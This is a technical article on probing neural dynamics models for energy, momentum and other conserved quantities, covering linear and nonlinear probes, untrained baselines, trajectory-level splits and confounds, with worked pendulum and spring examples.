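# Probing learned dynamics models for energy, momentum and other conserved quantities

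## What is a conserved quantity, and where could a network store one?

A conserved quantity is a property of a physical system that stays constant while the rest of the system changes. As a frictionless pendulum swings, for example, its angle and speed change, but its energy, which is calculated from both, stays the same. Neural networks can learn to predict such motion from recorded examples without being given the equations. Researchers have therefore asked whether a network that predicts a pendulum well has also learned about its energy. To find out, they usually freeze the trained network, record its internal activations while it makes predictions, and fit a simple regression, called a probe, from those activations to the energy. If the probe works on new data, the energy can be read from the network's activations. How informative this result is depends on the physics of the system and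 the network's inputs.

### States, trajectories and the conservation condition

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines its future. A pendulum needs two, the angle and the angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum that points straight down may be at rest or moving. A planet that moves in a plane needs four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, write the state as a vector z and its motion as dz/dt = f(z). The function f, called the flow, gives the direction and rate of change at every state. Newton's laws involve acceleration, a second derivative, but they fit this form because including the velocities in the state leaves only first derivatives. Waves and fluids fit too, once a grid of points replaces continuous space. A trajectory is the path that the state follows from one starting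 point.

A conserved quantity H is a function of the state that stays constant along every trajectory. By the chain rule, H changes along a trajectory at the rate ∇H · f, where the gradient ∇H is the vector that points in the direction in which H rises fastest. So H is conserved exactly when

∇H(z) · f(z) = 0

at every state z. The gradient is perpendicular to the flow, and the motion never climbs or descends in H. A constant function, such as H = 7 everywhere, passes this test too and carries no information. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, therefore adds a requirement that the quantity differ between trajectories.

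Liu and Tegmark's group lists four familiar conserved quantities for three bodies that attract one another in a plane: the total energy, the total angular momentum and the two components of total momentum. Total momentum is mass times velocity, summed over the bodies. Angular momentum measures rotation about a point, and its total is the sum of x·p_y − y·p_x over the bodies, where x and y are a body's coordinates and p_x and p_y are the components of its momentum. Each body's momentum changes as the others pull on it, but the total stays constant.

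Noether's theorem gives a conserved quantity for every continuous symmetry of a physical system (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*). Energy is conserved when the laws are the same at all times, momentum when they are the same in all places, and angular momentum when they are the same in all directions.

### The pendulum and its level sets

In units where mass, length and gravity all equal 1, Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022), in *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, write the frictionless pendulum as

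dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −sin θ,  E = ½ω² + (1 − cos θ),

with θ the angle from the downward vertical and ω the angular velocity. The first term of E is the energy of motion and the second the energy of height. The condition is easy to check by hand. The gradient of E is (sin θ, ω), the flow is (ω, −sin θ), and their product is ω sin θ − ω sin θ = 0. A pendulum that starts at rest from the horizontal has E = 1, and it passes the bottom at ω = √2, about 1.41, when all its energy is energy of motion.

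A level set contains all the states that share one value of a conserved quantity. On a plot with θ across and ω upwards, the pendulum's level sets are curves, and each trajectory stays on one curve. Low energies give small, nearly circular loops around the rest point, which represent back-and-forth swings. As the energy rises towards E = 2, the energy of a pendulum balanced upright, the loops grow and become eye-shaped. Above E = 2, the pendulum goes over the top and keeps turning, and the curves are open waves.

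The range of energies in a dataset affects how hard the energy is to represent. For small swings, E is close to ½(θ² + ω²), a sum of squares. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, kept the pendulum in their video experiment within 30 degrees of the vertical, and at 30 degrees the simple and exact formulas for potential energy differ by only about 2%. Bao's simulated pendulums start with much larger angles and speeds, and 17% of them go over the top.

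Friction adds a drag term to the pendulum's equation, giving dω/dt = −sin θ − cω. The energy E then changes at the rate −cω², so it falls whenever the pendulum moves, and trajectories cut inwards across the curves of constant E. The University of Maryland course page *A Sample Non-Linear System* works out the case c = 0.1, in which the rest point becomes a stable spiral. From its figures, a small swing loses roughly a quarter of its amplitude in each period. Bao uses the fact that every trajectory ends at the same rest point to show that the only continuous conserved quantities left are constants. A continuous function that is constant along each trajectory must equal its value at the rest point, so it has the same value on all of them. A damped pendulum is therefore a useful control, because a method that reports a continuous, non-constant conserved quantity for it has made a mistake.

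That argument depends on the conserved quantity being continuous. Liu and colleagues point out that a damped oscillator does conserve one quantity, a combination of its polar angle on the plot and the logarithm of its distance from rest. This quantity identifies the spiral that the state is on, but it isn't continuous at the rest point, because it cycles through all its values again and again nearby. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, and the ones that Liu and colleagues trained to find a conserved quantity did worst at intermediate damping, around 1 in their units.

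### When two conserved quantities are really one

Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. If E stays fixed, so do E² and √E. For a pendulum that swings back and forth, the angle at which it turns round is also fixed, since 1 − cos θ_max = E. So is the semi-major axis of a planet's orbit, which equals −1/(2E). A search for "something conserved" can return any of these, but how well a probe fits depends on which one it targets. A linear regression that fits E well may fit E² badly, even though the two carry the same information wherever E is positive.

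Two conserved quantities are independent if neither can be written as a function of the other. A larger set is independent if the gradients of its members are linearly independent at almost every state. According to *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024), physicists who speak of finding "all" the conservation laws of a system mean a largest possible set of independent ones. In d dimensions, such a set has at most d − 1 members. Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026) derive this limit from the perpendicularity condition in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, because every gradient must be at right angles to the flow and only d − 1 independent directions are at right angles to a given vector.

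The pendulum, with d = 2, can have only one conserved quantity, its energy. A planet in a plane around a fixed star has d = 4 and reaches the limit of three: energy, angular momentum and the direction of the ellipse. Lu and colleagues note that n independent conserved quantities confine a trajectory to a level set of dimension d − n, so the planet, like the pendulum, moves along a curve. The double pendulum, one pendulum hung from another, also has d = 4, but at high energy it conserves only its total energy, and its chaotic motion ranges over a three-dimensional level set. At low energy it behaves like two coupled springs and very nearly conserves a second quantity, so the number of conserved quantities can depend on the region of state space.

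Adriazola and colleagues show that every smooth system has the full d − 1 conserved quantities in a small enough neighbourhood of any state that is not at rest. Their simplest example is dx/dt = x, dy/dt = y, in which points move straight outwards from the origin. The ratio y/x is constant along each ray, but no smooth, non-constant function of it extends to the whole plane. A function that stays constant over a narrow sample of states is therefore weak evidence that the system has a conservation law.

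### What a learned dynamics model receives and stores

A learned dynamics model is a network that predicts a system's later states from earlier ones. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the current state, or a fixed window of past states, and returns the next state. The network has several layers between input and output. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new vector, called its activations or the hidden state at that layer. Training adjusts the weights between layers until the predictions come close to the recorded motion. The training error normally contains no term for energy.

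A network might hold energy in its hidden state in several ways. The most convenient for a researcher is a direction, where some weighted sum of the activations equals E and a linear probe can find the weights. The activations could instead hold copies of θ and ω, in which case recovering E requires a readout that can square ω and take the cosine of θ. It also matters where in the network the energy is stored. A network that reads a sequence has a hidden state for each time step, and one that handles video may have thousands, one for each small patch over a few frames. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, found that the 1–2% of patches around a moving object gave better readings than an average over the whole clip.

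What a successful probe shows depends heavily on the model's input. Some models receive the full state, so energy is a fixed function of their input. Models that receive only past positions must infer velocity from how those positions change, and models that receive images must also locate the object. A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point looks the same whether the pendulum is at rest (E = 0) or moving at ω = 3 (E = 4.5). Greydanus and colleagues therefore gave their video network pairs of consecutive frames, while Bao used a recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame. Kneifl and colleagues filmed simulated balls in flight under different strengths of gravity, which can't be determined from a single frame. If a probe can recover such a quantity from an image model, the network has at least combined information across frames, whereas the same score in a full-state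 model may show only that the network has kept its input.

### Decodable, used, conserved in prediction

Reports of "learned physics" often conflate three claims about a quantity such as energy. The first is that energy is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can recover it from the hidden states on data not used for fitting. The second is that the model uses energy, meaning that altering its encoding in the hidden state alters the prediction in the expected way. Testing this requires an intervention inside the network. The third is that the model's predictions conserve energy. This claim concerns only the output, and testing it involves running the model on its own predictions for many steps (a rollout), computing the energy of each predicted state, and checking whether it stays constant.

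Work on probing increasingly distinguishes between what can be decoded from a network and what the network represents or uses. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) says that linear probes measure what a fixed readout can decode, not what a model uses. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), a study of video generators, warns that decodability does not imply an explicit representation of physical laws.

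For a model that receives the full state there is a simple reason for the gap: predicting the next state does not require the energy. Take the crudest possible rule for a pendulum over a short time step Δt:

new θ = θ + Δt·ω,  new ω = ω − Δt·sin θ.

This rule does not compute E, yet with Δt = 0.01 and small swings, the error in a single step is less than one ten-thousandth of the swing's size. A network could learn this rule, or a much more accurate one, and a flexible probe could still recover E from its hidden states, because they contain both θ and ω. Liao and Cao argue more generally that the next state is a smooth function of the present state that happens to conserve energy, and that energy is redundant once a model has the full state. Training one of their networks to predict the next state of a simulated wave did not produce a linear encoding of energy. A linear probe explained only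 13% of the variance in energy, compared with 99% in a network trained on the same system for a target that depends on the energy.

The crude rule also shows how good predictions can break a conservation law. For small swings, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + Δt², which is 1.0001 here. After a thousand steps, about one and a half swings, the pendulum has gained 10% in energy. Greydanus and colleagues saw this kind of failure in trained networks when they compared an ordinary network with one built to conserve an energy-like quantity, on a frictionless mass on a spring. The two fitted individual data points about equally well, but in a long simulation the ordinary network's mass spiralled inwards as if there were friction. Some changes in energy can come from the data, however. In the simulator that Bao used, the textbook energy oscillates by about 12% without any lasting drift, so a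 rollout's energy error needs to be compared with the simulator's own before it is attributed to the model.

A model can also represent a conserved quantity internally when its predictions don't conserve it. Bao trained DreamerV3, a published recurrent model, on pendulum video and found an energy-like function of its hidden state that stayed almost constant while the model received real frames. The function drifted once the model ran on its own predictions. The evidence comes from three trained networks and one physical system.

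A model needs the energy E, or something equivalent, if its task is to output the angle at which a pendulum will turn round, because E determines that angle. A model that receives images is not given the velocity. It could carry the velocity forward from frame to frame, or it could carry the energy and the direction of motion instead, because the angle and the energy together determine the speed: |ω| = √(2(E − 1 + cos θ)).

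## How is a probe for energy or momentum built and checked?

Researchers usually start with a probe to find out whether a trained model encodes velocity, energy or both. Fitting the probe takes a few lines of code. Most of the work is in the comparisons, because a high score can result from the network's input, the probe's own flexibility or too few trajectories, rather than from anything the network learned.

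### From hidden states to a score

The researcher runs the frozen model on simulated trajectories, for which the simulator supplies the true energy or momentum, and stores the hidden state at every layer. Some tests instead fine-tune the network on the target, which changes the network they are testing. Each time step gives one row of data, with a hidden-state vector h and a label y. Video models produce many vectors per frame, so Kneifl and colleagues average the ones near the moving object. Each vector also covers several frames, so they average the label over the same frames.

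Some coordinates of a hidden state vary far more than others. Standardising removes this difference by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both numbers computed from the training data alone. The standard linear probe is a ridge regression, which chooses weights w and an offset b to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error and the second penalises large weights. If the rows of H are the standardised hidden states and y contains the labels with their mean subtracted, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy. The penalty matters because hidden states often have more coordinates than there are independent labels. In that case, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the training labels perfectly without the penalty (λ = 0).

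Researchers try a range of penalties λ and keep the one that gives the best predictions on validation data. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, a study of networks that generate human movement from text, chose λ for its first probes by leaving out one frame at a time. Other frames of the same motion stayed in the training data, so information could leak between training and validation. The study therefore repeated its main comparison with 15% of the training prompts set aside for validation.

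The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the probe's prediction, ȳ is the mean label and the sums run over trajectories that the probe has never met. Perfect predictions give 1. Guessing the mean every time gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number, with no lower limit.

The researcher repeats the fit for every layer, picks the best layer on validation data and only then computes the test score. Picking the layer on the test data inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) chose a transformer block by comparing blocks on the same 50 test sets they used for their headline correlation of 0.91 for gravitational force. The 0.91 is therefore probably a little high, though luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between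 it and the 0.45 reached by a linear probe on the raw input. Bao avoided this problem by choosing the main setting on three development models and then evaluating three others.

### What each kind of probe can find

A linear probe tests whether some weighted sum of the activations follows the energy on new trajectories, so it can fail even when the activations encode the energy nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this kind of failure with the state of a simulated cart that swings up a pole. They replaced the learned encoder with one of their own, so they knew that the full state was present. After they passed the state through an invertible nonlinear function, a linear probe recovered it poorly, while a nonlinear probe stayed at R² = 1. The same gap appeared with a learned encoder in *Identify then Realize* (2026),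 where the model learns dynamics from partial observations. Linear probes scored about 0.69 for the state of a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches, and nonlinear probes on the same vectors scored 1.00.

In the same cart experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the encoding perfect but added noise to the predicted transitions. Both kinds of probe stayed at R² = 1, while the controller that relied on those predictions earned less and less reward. A probe applied to encoded observations measures only what the encoding holds at one moment, so it can't detect errors in how the model predicts the next encoding.

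Random features make a probe nonlinear with little extra computation. The researcher multiplies the hidden state by a fixed random matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and fits a ridge regression to the output. Only the last step involves fitting, so the formula above still applies. A small-network probe also learns the earlier weights; Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. If either probe recovers a pendulum's energy, the probe may have computed it from an angle and angular velocity stored in the hidden state.

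It helps to run both the linear and small-network probes at each layer. In a transformer trained on orbits, Internò and colleagues found that a small network outperformed the linear probe in the early layers but not in the deep ones. The early layers already contained the information about the force, and later layers rearranged it into a form that the linear probe could recover.

A small network can also fail because it has too little data. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* tests whether compressed video reveals that an event is physically impossible. A small network trained on about 290 videos ranked the possible clip above its impossible partner in only 54% of pairs, where chance is 50%, and linear probes did no better. But a linear probe got 78% of pairs right when it was given the absolute size of the change between frames in each region of the picture.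 A few fixed transformations such as this one are worth trying before concluding that a quantity is absent.

The Taylor probe puts the flexibility on the other side of the equation. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers “Do” Physics?*, introduced it because a network might store some function of a quantity in place of the quantity itself. For a quantity I, the probe looks for coefficients such that

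a₁I + a₂I² + … + aₙIⁿ

equals a weighted sum of the activations. They fit both sides at once with canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds the most strongly correlated pair of directions in two sets of variables, and they stop at n = 5. A quantity is linearly encoded if n = 1 is enough, nonlinearly encoded if higher powers are needed, and otherwise not encoded. Their first test used 25 small transformers that had to infer the slope w of a line y = wx from examples. Some stored w, some stored a quadratic function of it and many of the smallest stored neither.

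The Taylor probe is better for finding whether the hidden state stores a function of energy, and a small network is better for finding whether the hidden state contains the information needed to compute it. For example, take a mass on a spring whose position x and velocity v both range evenly over positive and negative values, and let the hidden state be a copy of x and v. Every power of the energy has the same value at (x, v) and (−x, −v), so no power correlates with x or v, and the Taylor probe scores 0. A small network can score close to 1. The Taylor probe's result also needs care when a quantity w can be negative, because a dynamics model that stores only w² can score well even though it has lost the sign of w.

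Kantamneni and colleagues also run the regression backwards, predicting the hidden state from w and w². This reverse probe measures how much of the activations' variance the quantity explains. An ordinary probe doesn't measure this, and can reach a high R² from a direction that accounts for very little of the variance.

Sometimes every probe fails because the network doesn't represent the quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues give a simple example of how a network might predict well without it. Given one point (x₁, y₁) on a line through the origin, a network can find the y-value at x₂ by computing the slope y₁/x₁ and multiplying by x₂, or by computing x₂/x₁ and multiplying by y₁. Both methods give the same answer, but only the first computes the slope. Training can also leave out something the task needs. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio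 and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on scenes with two balls, one moving freely and one under external control. Distances between the encoder's hidden states correlated at 0.40 with differences in the free ball's position and at −0.001 with differences in the controlled ball's. This measure is coarser than a probe, so it could have missed a faint trace of the controlled ball.

### An untrained network can score 0.94

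A probe's score is weak evidence of what the network learned in training unless the same probe has also been fitted to a randomly initialised copy of the network. The mass on a spring illustrates why. Its energy is E = (x² + v²)/2, where x and v are independent and uniform on [−1, 1].

A linear probe cannot recover the energy from the raw state. The best weight on x is proportional to the covariance of E with x, which depends on the averages of x³ and x·v². Both averages are zero because positive and negative values of x cancel, so the weight is zero. The best weight on v is zero for the same reason. The best probe therefore predicts the mean energy, 1/3, for every state, which gives R² = 0.

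Now pass the state through four untrained ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the four inputs be x, −x, v and −v. The first two outputs add up to |x| and the last two to |v|, so a linear probe on the units can use |x| and |v|. Write u = |x|, which is uniform on [0, 1]. The averages of u, u², u³ and u⁴ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which gives

- variance of u: 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12
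- variance of u²: 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45
- covariance of u and u²: 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

The share of the variance of u² that a straight line in u explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

(1/12)² / (1/12 × 4/45) = 15/16 ≈ 0.94.

The velocity term has the same ratio and is independent of the position term, so the ratio for the whole energy is also 15/16. The fitted probe is ½|x| + ½|v| − 1/6. Differences of the units' outputs can also reproduce x and v, but these do not improve the fit, by the symmetry argument above.

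The score rose from 0 to 0.94 without any training, because the ReLU function has a bend that lets a sum of units approximate a parabola. A real untrained network has many more units, which bend at different places, so it can approximate the parabola more closely. Bao found a similar effect in untrained copies of DreamerV3, where the correlation between readouts and a pendulum's energy reached 0.91.

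An untrained baseline should use the same architecture, probe and tuning as the trained network. It should also be repeated with several random initialisations, since scores can differ widely between them. The margin between the trained and untrained scores is the evidence of learning. The main comparisons of Internò and colleagues include several alternative readouts but no untrained network, so they don't show how much of the linear structure came from training.

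### Matching the input baseline

The second comparison applies the probe to the model's input. A network's layers can make information about a quantity easier to extract, but they cannot add information that the input and the network's other sources lack (the data-processing inequality). If the model receives the full state, a layer that scores higher than the input has therefore only made the energy easier to extract, and the size of its advantage depends on the kind of probe. In the spring example, a linear probe on the input scores 0, so almost any hidden layer would look good by comparison, but a probe that can use x² and v² scores exactly 1.

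*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* measured how much a probe's apparent advantage can depend on the baseline. Its models generate a movement in stages, and at each stage they output an estimate of the finished motion. One target was balance, calculated from where the body's centre of mass is heading relative to the feet. In the usual comparison, a fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe reached R² = 0.84 on the best layer and 0.72 on the model's own estimate, which suggested that the layer held information missing from the estimate. The study then tuned linear and small-network readouts equally carefully for both, and gave the estimate's readout physical measurements computed from the estimate. The estimate then scored 0.89 and the layer 0.86.

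The study also fitted one readout to the estimate and the layer together. This approach, called conditional probing, measures what the layer adds as the gain over the estimate alone. For balance, the gain was 0.000. To check that the procedure could detect a gain this small, the study planted an artificial signal in the activations that raised a linear readout's R² by 0.005, and the procedure detected it. Few probing studies include such a positive control, and without one a null result may only mean that the test was weak.

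Which readout scores best can depend on the amount of training data. With 25 training prompts, a single number, the balance computed directly from the estimate, scored 0.78, while tuned probes scored 0.76 on the full estimate and 0.62 on the layer. With about 200 prompts, both probes scored higher than the balance. A comparison at one sample size can therefore favour the simpler or the richer readout for reasons unrelated to the model.

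The baseline must also receive everything that the model receives. For pendulum video that means several frames, so *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of consecutive frames. A baseline probe on a single frame would be unfairly weak if the model received a sequence. Kneifl and colleagues' models receive a noisy compressed video and a clean first frame, so their baseline joins the two and averages them over the same region as the activations.

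The probe and the input baseline should also use the same form of readout, but a comparison by Internò and colleagues uses different ones. One of their targets is the total internal energy of a simulated gas, which equals 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole grid. Their probe on the hidden states applies the same few weights at every grid cell and sums the results. Pressure is one of the model's inputs, so a readout of that form on the inputs could give pressure a weight of 1.5 and everything else zero, and it would be nearly exact apart from the change over one time step. Their input baseline instead fits a separate weight for every variable at every cell. Its correlation with the true energy was only 0.32, against 0.83 for the probe, but much of that gap may reflect the number of weights rather than the network.

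### Twenty trajectories give twenty labels

A dataset contains fewer independent labels for a conserved quantity than for position or velocity. For example, 20 trajectories of 32 steps each give 640 rows, but energy is constant within a trajectory, so there are only 20 independent energy labels.

Suppose also that the hidden state has 5,120 coordinates that are unrelated to energy and to one another but, like energy, stay constant within each trajectory. In a video model, such coordinates might encode the colour of the ball or the brightness of the room. How strongly will the luckiest of them correlate with energy? For n independent, normally distributed pairs, a chance correlation r can be converted to the statistic

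t = r √((n − 2)/(1 − r²)),

whose distribution is in standard tables. With n = 20, one coordinate in 5,120 will exceed about 4.66 in size, and solving for r gives 0.74. If the 640 rows really were independent, the threshold would be about 3.75 and r would be 0.15. An analyst who counts rows would regard 0.74 as overwhelming evidence, although a meaningless coordinate is expected to reach it. Squared, it amounts to 55% of the variance in energy. With 200 trajectories, the number of videos that Kneifl and colleagues rendered for each of their scenarios, the figure falls to about 0.26.

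A regression on all the coordinates is even more prone to overfitting, because 5,120 weights can fit 20 labels perfectly. Bao had a similar imbalance, with 1,819 candidate terms and 52 trajectories, and restricted the final search to eight combinations of the terms.

Held-out data exposes this overfitting only if the split keeps trajectories whole. If the analyst randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training, each trajectory contributes about 26 steps to the training set and 6 to the test set, all with the same energy. The probe can then identify a test step's trajectory from its colour or brightness and output the energy label from training. In this example the test R² would be close to 1, even though the hidden state contains nothing about energy. Identifying the trajectory no longer helps when whole trajectories are held out. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider split their 1,000 episodes this way,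 and Kneifl and colleagues do the same with videos.

Shuffling the labels checks the whole procedure. The researcher breaks the link between hidden states and energies, refits everything and expects a score near zero. The shuffle has to move the 20 energies between trajectories and keep each one constant within its new trajectory. Shuffling all 640 rows separately would destroy the constancy that lets a faulty split leak energies from the training data to the test data. The control would then score near zero even with a faulty split, and the researcher would mistake the leak for a real result. Kneifl and colleagues shuffled targets across whole videos 50 times, with the same folds, penalties and averaging as in the real analysis, and obtained a mean R² of −0.056. A slightly negative value is normal for held-out data, since a probe fitted to noise predicts a little worse than the mean does.

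John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for language models in 2019 to separate what a representation contains from what a probe can memorise. A version for physics would give every trajectory a random number in place of its energy, train the probe on some steps and test it on other steps of the same trajectories. The probe can succeed only by memorising which number belongs to which trajectory. If it does as well on the random numbers as on the real energies under the same split, its score for energy is not evidence that the representation contains energy. More flexible probes tend to memorise more, so each type of probe needs its own control.

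Error bars should follow the same rule. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts rather than single frames. For a conserved quantity, the equivalent unit is the trajectory. The momentum of a single body changes from step to step, so each trajectory supplies more than one label, but neighbouring steps are so similar that counting each one as a separate sample still overstates the evidence.

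### Testing outside the training range

Many different functions are hard to tell apart within a narrow range of energies, so Internò and colleagues fit their probes on ordinary simulations and test them on simulations with parameters, such as the mass of a star, outside the range that the model trained on. A probe that relies on a correlation that holds only within a narrow range should fail on these test simulations.

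The choice of score then matters a great deal. If the untrained ReLU probe keeps its formula, ½|x| + ½|v| − 1/6, on larger motions in which |x| and |v| are uniform between 1 and 2, it underestimates the energy by 1 on average, because the true energy grows with the squares of x and v. R² falls from 0.94 to −2.1, but the correlation between prediction and energy is 0.996, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset.

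Kneifl and colleagues found this pattern when they moved their probes to scenes with a different floor, object, camera angle or number of balls. Without adjustment, the probes had a median correlation of 0.896 across 57 tests, but their median R² was only 0.16, and R² was negative in 26 tests. They concluded that the direction in the hidden state had carried over while its scale and zero point had shifted, and they refitted only those two numbers on ten videos from each new scene. Their conclusion is reasonable, and refitting two numbers is a much stricter test than refitting the whole probe. But an untrained layer passes the same test almost perfectly in the spring example, so a transfer result needs an untrained baseline as much as an ordinary score does.

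### Quantities that vary together

A probe fitted to one quantity may succeed by tracking another. For example, heavier balls tend to have more momentum. Kneifl and colleagues gave all their balls the same density, which makes larger balls heavier, because mass, and hence momentum, could not otherwise be inferred from a video. As a result, total mass correlates with momentum at 0.71 and with kinetic energy at 0.73. Squaring these correlations gives the scores of a probe that recovers only total mass, about 0.50 for momentum and 0.53 for kinetic energy. Momentum and kinetic energy also correlate with each other at 0.85, so a perfect momentum probe would score 0.72 for kinetic energy even if the model did not encode kinetic energy separately.

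The simplest remedy is to report how well the confounding quantity predicts the target on its own and judge the probe by how much it improves on that. Another is to score the probe within groups. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* subtracts each prompt's average from both the predictions and the true values, so that recognising the prompt does not raise the score. The same could be done for momentum by grouping examples of equal mass, so that only velocity differs within each group.

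In a narrow dataset, quantities can be correlated even when no physical law links them. *Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations* (2026) fits a ridge probe for the kinetic energy of a simulated fluid and reaches R² = 0.989 on held-out trajectories. A single control at the boundary drives the fluid and can produce only a narrow family of flows, in which the kinetic energy nearly determines the whole velocity field. That suits the paper's purpose of steering the fluid, but it makes the score ambiguous as evidence about energy, because many other measures of the flow's strength would rise and fall with the energy across these flows and could be decoded about as well.

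A label can also mix two questions, such as whether a body is falling and how fast it falls. In the human-movement study, a probe for the downward acceleration of a body in the air scored 0.82 on the best layer. Most of the labelled frames came from faulty motions in which the body hovered and barely fell, so the probe could score well by separating hovering from falling. When the study kept only the bodies that really fell, a linear probe for how fast they fell scored 0.27, and 0.37 on a larger set of jumps.

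## Do models of pendulums and springs encode position, velocity and energy?

Networks trained on pendulum video encode the angle and angular velocity, and small probes recover both accurately. The evidence that they encode energy is weaker. Energy is a function of the angle and angular velocity, so a flexible enough probe will recover it from any network that encodes both. Some of the models also have an energy-like function built into their design.

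### Angle and angular velocity from real video

Martini and colleagues trained their model on up to 1,000 one-second videos of a real rod pendulum, some swinging back and forth and some going over the top. An encoder turns two consecutive frames into a short vector, and a second network predicts how that vector will change by the next frame. Training pushes each prediction closer to the true next vector than to vectors from other moments. The model never reconstructs an image or receives an angle, velocity or energy. The researchers built in the assumption that the vector changes only a little between frames, but no conservation law.

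When the vector had only one number, probes recovered neither the angle nor the angular velocity accurately. With two numbers, both errors dropped sharply, and longer vectors brought little further gain. This is expected, because the pendulum's state has two dimensions, and a continuous encoding in one number must give some different states the same value. An estimate of how much information each vector carries about the next, which requires no labels, also levelled off at two numbers. One frame was enough to recover the angle, but the error in angular velocity fell only when the encoder received two frames.

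These results come from the best of ten training runs for each setting. Martini and colleagues chose the runs for their main results by the label-free estimate, which they computed on the same 200 videos they used to test the probes. The results therefore show what the method can achieve, and a single run may do much worse. With two numbers and a small-network probe, the lowest angle error among the ten runs was 0.28°, while the mean was 13.5°. When the encoder had eight numbers instead of two, the mean error fell to 0.23°, and the vectors still varied in only about two independent directions.

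The study reports no probe scores for an untrained encoder. This matters less than it would for a wide network, because an encoder that outputs only two numbers is much less likely to produce useful features by chance, as the untrained spring example did when it scored 0.94. The same probes failed when the encoder output only one number, which is also a useful control.

The evidence for energy is a plot in which Martini and colleagues coloured the two-number vectors by total energy. The colours varied smoothly and the bands of equal energy followed the trajectories, but any smooth code for the full state would look like this. The researchers do not claim that the network learned conserved quantities quantitatively, and such a claim would need its own test because the angle error varies so much between runs. In the units used earlier, where a pendulum released from the horizontal has E = 1,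 an angle error of 13.5° at the horizontal shifts the computed energy by about 0.23, while an error of 0.28° shifts it by about 0.005.

### A velocity that a linear probe half misses

A second model has much more physics built in. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) trains an encoder on simulated video to turn each frame into 32 numbers, called q. A fixed formula then fits a curve to the last four values of q, and the curve's slope gives another 32 numbers, called p. The velocity information in p therefore comes from the design, because if q follows the pendulum's angle, q's rate of change must depend on the angular velocity.

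They tested the encoding on a pendulum driven by a random torque, whose energy is not conserved. A ridge probe recovered the angular velocity from q and p with R² = 0.49. A nearest-neighbour probe, which averages the labels of the 25 most similar training examples, reached 0.89, and a small network reached 0.99. On a frictionless pendulum, the ridge probe scored 0.45 and the nearest-neighbour probe scored 0.975.

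The flexible probes are unlikely to have created the velocity themselves. They can rearrange the information in a vector, but they cannot recover a velocity from a single frame, which is all that the encoder of the comparison model, LeWorldModel, receives. On that encoder's output for the driven pendulum, all three kinds of probe scored slightly below zero.

The same comparison shows how much the result depends on where the probe is attached. LeWorldModel's predictor receives the codes of three consecutive frames, and after one predictor step, a probe could read angular velocity with an R² of about 0.90. A researcher who probed only the encoder would have concluded that the model had no information about velocity.

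Yalovetzky and colleagues also tried a version of LeWorldModel whose encoder receives three frames but treats the first and last identically. Reversing the frames makes no difference to this encoder, so it cannot distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise motion. Probes recovered the speed |ω| with R² = 0.92, but R² was only −0.12 for the signed angular velocity. Energy contains ω², so it is the same for both directions. A probe could therefore recover energy very accurately from an encoder like this, even though the encoder lacks the direction of motion needed to predict where the pendulum goes next. A high score for energy does not show that the encoder represents the full state.

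### What the gap between linear and nonlinear probes means

A simple code shows how a velocity can be fully present and still defeat a linear probe. Suppose that q holds sin θ and cos θ, a natural choice for an angle that wraps around. By the chain rule, the rates of change in p are ω cos θ and −ω sin θ. The angular velocity can be recovered exactly as

ω = cos θ · (ω cos θ) − sin θ · (−ω sin θ),

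but this formula multiplies entries of q by entries of p, and a linear probe can only add them with fixed weights. The best it can do is use ω cos θ as a stand-in for ω. If θ and ω are independent and both are spread symmetrically around zero, the score is

R² = (mean of cos θ)² / (mean of cos² θ).

For angles spread evenly within 30° of the vertical, this gives 0.998, compared with 0.81 within 90° and 0 over the full circle. The code is the same in all three cases, and a probe that can multiply would score 1 each time. The frictionless pendulums in the LeHami experiments start at angles drawn from the whole circle, so a ridge score of about one half isn't evidence that half the velocity is missing. Any other curved code for the angle produces the same kind of gap.

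The model in *Identify then Realize* has a similar gap, although its encoder has no physical structure built in. On the Duffing oscillator, linear probes scored about 0.69 for the state and nonlinear probes 1.00. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads 21 successive observations, trained together with an unconstrained differential equation that predicts its future codes. Physical structure comes only in a second stage, which freezes the encoder and fits equations with separate terms for conserving and dissipating energy.

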